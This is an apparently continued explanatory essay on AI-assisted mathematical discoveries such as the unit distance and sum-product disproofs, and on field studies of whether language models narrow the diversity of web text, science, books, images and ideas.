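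AI may be mainly good at finding counterexamples. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) explains that these suit a machine search because a single example is enough to disprove a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. It lists ten conjectures that AI helped to disprove in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

But most of the new results are not counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October 2026 release, which included solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share at 78 of the 372, or 21 per cent.

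Some of these proofs combine methods that people had developed for other purposes. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave in the long run). He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated.

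This resembles the bench vise, which combined a screw with a lever. A model that has learned from every branch of mathematics can make connections that specialists miss, but it could use Sauer's trick only because someone had already worked it out. If people stopped developing separate lines of work, models would have fewer human methods to combine, though they might increasingly build on methods of their own.

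In other cases, AI has contributed a much larger search but no new method. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the highest known rank was at least 28 in 2006 and at least 29 in 2024. AI-assisted searches raised it to 30 and 31 in August 2026 and to 32 by November, after people had searched roughly 10 billion billion curves.

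All the new curves came from a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took a leading part in the search, has since found several other surfaces that work, which adds some variety to the method. But mathematicians who spoke to Quanta Magazine saw no sign that anyone, human or machine, had the new idea needed to determine whether ranks have a limit.

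Different models may also make the same discoveries. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in the plane. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. If this is typical, several models will add less variety than several independent groups of people would. But this is only one case, and people also often make the same discovery independently. There may also be few good routes to this proof.

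People still choose most of the questions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems to try, and a ranking by mentions in papers measures progress on questions that mathematicians already cared about. So far, most of the evidence that AI systems add variation concerns new answers and methods rather than new questions.

### A test outside the loop

Models that can settle famous conjectures still tend to use stock metaphors, such as comparing time to a river. The difference is that a system can check whether a mathematical argument works. In Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners, beliefs settle at the learners' prior because the learners never test them against outcomes. The machines in the network game, however, received a score, and AlphaGo received the result of each game.

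With such a test, a system can be useful even if it usually fails. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried. That rate would be too low for medical advice, but a mathematician can discard the failures and keep the rest. Like the bad copies in Henrich's model, the failures do no lasting harm.

The test is most useful when checking a result is much easier than finding it. Andrej Dujella's web page *Rank ≥ 32* gives one of the record curves and 32 points on it. Anyone with a computer can check that the points satisfy the curve's equation, then use a standard calculation to confirm that they are independent.

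A program called Lean can check that every step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof. Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one that mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to compare the two, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof by hand. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* mentions an attempted disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture that reportedly failed because the AI system used a kind of group that the conjecture doesn't cover.

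Essays and opinions have no comparable test. Developers can train a model on people's ratings, but raters tend to favour familiar text, so more search may just produce more typical text. A test has to reward what works even when it looks strange, such as the three losses in the network game.

Many practical questions fall between these extremes. A sowing date can be tested, but a garden gives only one harvest a year, so neither a gardener nor an AI system can try a thousand dates. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that automated laboratories can test many recipes quickly, so chemistry may be closer to mathematics. The same AI model could therefore expand what people know about proofs or molecules while making their essays more alike.

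A discovery can pass a test and still be undesirable in some ways. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people may have ethical or social reasons for leaving some strategies unexplored, and a test score would not reflect those reasons.

### Learning the method or only the result

People can benefit from a discovery without learning how to make similar discoveries, but they have to understand a method to build on it themselves. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than people can, but Brinkmann and colleagues say it has not yet given people new intuitions about proteins the way AlphaGo did about Go.

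In the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitable grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs for arbitrarily large n, where ε is a fixed positive number.

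Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain the idea's origins in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Erdős's grid uses one of the simplest number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. The model used an endless sequence of ever larger fields. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them in the theory of error-correcting codes. Some had also thought of using number fields to disprove the conjecture, but most experts probably believed it was true, so they had little reason to persist and, like the players who avoided losses, left a promising approach largely unexplored.

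Alon and eight colleagues also simplified and generalised the proof. The model's version needed many prime numbers with a special property, and Will Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough. With one particular choice of primes, they get an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is only slightly above Erdős's conjectured limit but enough to disprove his conjecture.

A week after OpenAI's announcement, people used the same approach to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The sum-product conjecture holds that a large set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. The numbers from 1 to 100, for example, have few sums but many products, while the first hundred powers of 2 have few products but many sums. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for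 real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) say the unit distance result inspired them to try number fields again. Their construction needed much less number theory than the model's.

Others soon extended this work to related problems in *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026). *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that an AI agent using that model also disproved the conjecture. The paper's human author used the same family of models to help understand the agent's proofs before verifying them. AI can therefore help people learn new methods as well as find them.

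In these cases, people clearly absorbed the method. But these problems are famous and attracted leading experts, and nine mathematicians can't give the same attention to each of several hundred results published on one day. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. For the rest, readers can't see which approaches the model abandoned, although failed attempts often help people working on related problems.

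The Decoder reports that Terence Tao expects proofs to arrive faster than mathematicians can explain them and work them into textbooks. Timothy Gowers fears that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, and that the literature could grow enormously while no human community understands it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results, but only if they understood those ideas.

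In the terms of the network experiment, the new proofs are hard to discover and a checker can show that they work, but many may be too difficult or too numerous to pass on. A written proof can't decay the way a craft does, so the results are unlikely to be lost, but fewer people could be able to extend them. AI systems might then do more of that work, and mathematical knowledge would keep growing while people understood a smaller share of it.

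## Evidence from outside the laboratory

The theorems that AI systems have proved are easy to count, but ideas that people would have had without AI leave no record. Researchers who look for narrowing across a whole society therefore have to infer it from changes in what people write, ask, study and sell. They have found clear changes in wording but much weaker evidence that ideas have narrowed, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT.

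### How much of the web comes from models

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sample of 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24 per cent of pages in the latest crawl contained text a model had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

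| Kind of page | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| On the sites that are most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

AI detectors make mistakes, so the researchers corrected their figures for them. They used pages from before ChatGPT to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and texts of known origin to estimate how often they miss AI writing. The corrected figures could still be too high if people have picked up writing habits from the models and detectors now mistake their work for AI writing.

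Someone who mostly reads well-known sites will see less AI text than the overall figure suggests, because small businesses, local organisations and personal sites account for most of the growth. Chatbots may read more of it, since AI-generated pages made up a larger share of the pages ChatGPT cited in Druck and Smith's study.

Graphite, which ran that study, also found that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The share across all pages can still rise, because new pages are more likely than old ones to contain AI text.

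These figures give a rough idea of how much model-influenced text could enter training data before companies filter it. They don't measure diversity, and a page whose author asked a chatbot to fix the grammar counts the same as one a chatbot wrote from scratch.

### Changes in vocabulary

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and tested 14,484 common words for a change in trend after 2022. Use surged for 796 words, declined for 199, and rose and then dropped for 71. Scientists now write "underscore" and "emphasize" more often, and "good" and "happen" less often. "Delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

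Language models are by far the most plausible cause. The changes were largest in computer science, where researchers adopted the models early, and smallest in mathematics. Larger networks or better search engines would not explain why the use of "delve" in particular rose and then fell as developers updated their models and people learned to recognise the word.

The affected words make up about 7 per cent of the common words that Bekkerman and colleagues tested. They call the affected vocabulary negligible because the papers contain tens of millions of different words, but most of those must be extremely rare, so the comparison makes the affected share look too small. Still, the variety of words within a typical 50-word passage showed no significant change in trend after 2022 in any of the five disciplines. This measures variety within each paper, so different papers could still have become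 more alike.

Speech seems to have changed too. Yakura and others found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became more common in academic talks and podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with a model's help, but that is less likely in conversational podcasts.

Sourati and colleagues report that writing styles on Reddit have also become less varied, making it harder to infer a writer's personality or background. They acknowledge that global communication technology was already reducing variation in language before language models existed. The vocabulary studies show that people adopt some of what models produce, but a scientist who writes "underscore" instead of "show" may be reporting the same idea.

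### What people ask chatbots

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a change in ideas. They suggest that models learn beliefs from users and repeat them, which makes users more confident in those beliefs. Suppose a gardener tells a chatbot that late sowing works, and the developer trains the next version on the conversation. If that version recommends late sowing, the gardener may take the recommendation as independent confirmation and count the same evidence twice.

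In their mathematical model, one AI system exchanges beliefs with N − 1 people. The system gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the system's belief a weight λ₂. Each time old evidence travels from people to the system and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially and outweighs people's new observations, so everyone becomes confident in a wrong answer. If it is below 1, everyone eventually learns the truth. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

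That may overstate the danger, because a system with a million users would probably give each of them much less weight. If λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and false beliefs take over only if people trust the system more than they trust themselves.

Qiu and colleagues then analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the top and specific ones below. Their main measure of diversity was how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lay in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

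Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three of the website's switches to a new model version that had enough data to analyse. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between people and for changes over time. All six measures suggested lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

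An update can change what people ask without changing what they believe. If a new version is better at programming, for example, people may use it for more programming and take other questions elsewhere. The researchers say they don't know why diversity dropped. The data also don't show that the new versions had learned from earlier users, which the proposed loop requires.

### Fewer public answers

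When people ask a chatbot a question, the answer usually stays private, which could reduce the supply of new text for training later language models. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examined Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to it, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

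The comparison makes this some of the strongest field evidence that AI caused a change. Posting fell among both experienced and inexperienced users, and the quality of posts did not change significantly, so the site lost more than just its weakest posts. Something else could have affected Stack Overflow at the same time, but it would have had to leave all the comparison sites unaffected. Researchers could not repeat the comparison today, because capable models are available in Russia and China and have become very good at mathematics.

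Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) found a more selective effect in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*. They compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with those that did not. Among newly created, popular articles, editing and viewing fell more for those that resembled ChatGPT's version. Interest in those subjects may have faded faster for other reasons. If people stop editing mainly where a chatbot already has the information, the missing edits may be the ones that would have added least.

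### The topics scientists study

AI can help individual scientists while drawing them towards the same subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, 0.75 per cent of which used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But a random batch of AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of subjects than a batch of other papers, measured by the spread of their embeddings. Papers that cited the same AI study cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI study.

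Hao and colleagues conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison doesn't establish this. A narrow group of AI papers makes science as a whole narrower only if the scientists who wrote them would otherwise have worked on more varied topics. Papers that share any method probably resemble one another, so comparing AI with another tool, such as gene sequencing, would help. The researchers found that scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, and they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause. Most of their data also come from before chatbots, when "AI" usually meant methods such as image classifiers.

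*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed 227 million works and also found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics. This supports the pattern, but the study used the same database and kind of comparison, so it has the same weakness.

By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Both results can be true, because each AI paper may combine ideas in a new way while AI papers as a group remain similar. The creativity scores may be inflated, since Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI papers attract more citations than they seem to deserve.

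Bekkerman and colleagues tested whether whole disciplines have narrowed, which the comparisons above do not show. They measured the average distance between pairs of papers in each year, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap in terminology) to 1 (no overlap). Diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell steadily from 2015, well before ChatGPT was released, as researchers concentrated on subjects such as deep learning.

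Standard statements about licences, data and authors' roles supplied many of the shared terms behind an apparent decline in diversity in the health and life sciences. Diversity seemed to fall faster after 2022, as a theory of AI-driven narrowing would predict, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated most of the decline.

This is good evidence against a large, sudden narrowing of science, but weaker evidence against a gradual one. Two random papers have so little in common that the average distance is always close to 1, so a few rare topics could easily disappear without noticeably changing it. In addition, many papers published in 2025 came from projects that scientists planned before they had access to good models.

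Changes in research should appear in grant proposals before they appear in published papers. Ding and colleagues cite research which found that AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to be funded but less distinct from earlier work. Research could also narrow further if scientists let AI choose their questions. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas, which were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. However, this was an experiment, and it compared untested ideas with finished papers.

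### Books

According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, new e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI-generated text. The average new book had fewer readers and lower ratings than before, but the number of modestly popular books increased.

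The benefit to readers is uncertain. Economists measure it as consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. In a later version of their paper, they put the gain for 2025 at 7 per cent, and in the current abstract they write that AI books raised the surplus "only modestly".

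This kind of estimate also says little about diversity. In the simplest version of the method, surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where δ is the appeal of each book. With one book of appeal 0, this is ln 2, or 0.69. Adding an identical book raises it to ln 3, or 1.10, although readers have gained nothing new. Reimers and Waldfogel used a more elaborate version that reduces this problem by treating some books as closer substitutes than others, but their data show how many people read the books, not how much the texts differ.

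*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the texts of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction. Books with more than 25 per cent AI text made up 20 per cent of titles but 12.1 per cent of early sales. Their share of all sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. Among the bestsellers, these books reused more rare phrases from existing books than human-written ones. That suggests their wording is less novel, but it doesn't show that the books resemble one another, because they could borrow from different sources.

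Competition from AI could also discourage human authors. Revenue per title for books without AI text fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI books arrived latest and in the smallest numbers. Readers' tastes may also have shifted for reasons unrelated to AI. So far, authors don't seem to be giving up. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors released more books overall and kept up their output of books without AI.

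### Images and news

In a study of an online image market, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images displaced other images but increased the variety and quality of what people bought. They compared changes across parts of the market that AI affected to different degrees, which gives better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison. Many new sellers entered the market, and their images more than made up for the variety lost when other sellers produced less.

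AI's effect on diversity can also depend on how varied the existing material is. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), AI rewriting made news coverage more diverse where the existing articles were similar, and less diverse where they were already varied. The rewritten articles also left out information. One model omitted the names of people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human writers adapting the same sources.

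Artbreeder, a website where people use AI to modify one another's pictures, comes closer to a transmission chain. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, collected 130,882 images from 368 "remix parties", each starting from a single picture. They report that images became simpler and drifted towards common themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

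The drift was very weak. When the number of remixes separating an image from the starting picture was one standard deviation higher, the image was only 0.04 standard deviations closer to the images it came from. It was also slightly more complex and no less novel. Images became slightly simpler and less novel as a party went on, but both effects were about 0.01 standard deviations. The researchers identified the common themes by looking at the images, not with a statistical test.

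People also partly determined which images spread. They gave more likes to novel images but were slightly less likely to remix them, perhaps because ordinary pictures are easier to modify. They were also asked to keep some aspect of the original, which would limit novelty. There were no similar parties in which people worked without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the drift came from the image generator.

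### Why cause is hard to establish

A decline in diversity after ChatGPT's release is not enough to show that ChatGPT caused it. Search engines, social media and larger professional networks were already directing people to the same material before 2022. Openings in Go, for instance, had been losing diversity since the 1980s. Computer science papers became much longer during the pandemic and then stopped growing, which could also look like an effect of AI in a study that began in 2020.

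Researchers often estimate a technology's effect by comparing people who use it with people who don't. But people who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't. Non-users also read what users write. Suppose AI reduces the diversity of users' work from 0.80 to 0.60, and the diversity of non-users' work falls from 0.80 to 0.70 because they pick up ideas from users. The comparison gives an effect of 0.10, although the effect on users was 0.20. If diversity fell equally in both groups, the comparison would show no effect.

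About a quarter of web pages contain AI text, so hardly anyone who reads online is completely unaffected. Writing from before 2022 is free of chatbots' influence, but it comes from a different period.

### What would separate the explanations

The main explanations predict different patterns, so better data could distinguish them:

| Explanation | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| People copy a model's answers | Users of different models converge on different favourites, and change when their model changes |
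| Platforms and networks spread what is popular | People converge whether or not they use AI, and the trend starts before they adopt it |
| People are settling on what works best | The surviving ideas perform better than the ones that disappear |
| Different people are now writing, or formats have changed | The decline disappears when researchers follow the same people and remove standard text |

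Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies could run the most informative experiments. A company could give randomly chosen users a version of its chatbot that offers more varied answers, then measure the diversity of what they write elsewhere. Assigning whole schools, firms or towns to each version would be better, because people influence their neighbours. Independent researchers could run similar experiments on a smaller scale with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

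Researchers who can't run an experiment can still check whether their method finds effects where none should exist. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) uses trends from before 2023 to predict how broad papers' topics should have been in 2023–2025, then compares the prediction with what scientists published. It repeats the test with false starting dates in 2017, 2019 and 2020. If publications depart from the predicted trend just as much at those dates, a departure after 2022 is poor evidence that AI was responsible.

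Researchers would also have to follow ideas from a chatbot's answer to a published text, and then into the next model's training data. No outside researcher can currently trace this whole path, because companies hold the conversations and training sets, and the published texts are scattered across the web. To learn whether any loss of diversity matters, researchers would also need to record results, such as gardeners' harvests as well as their sowing dates.
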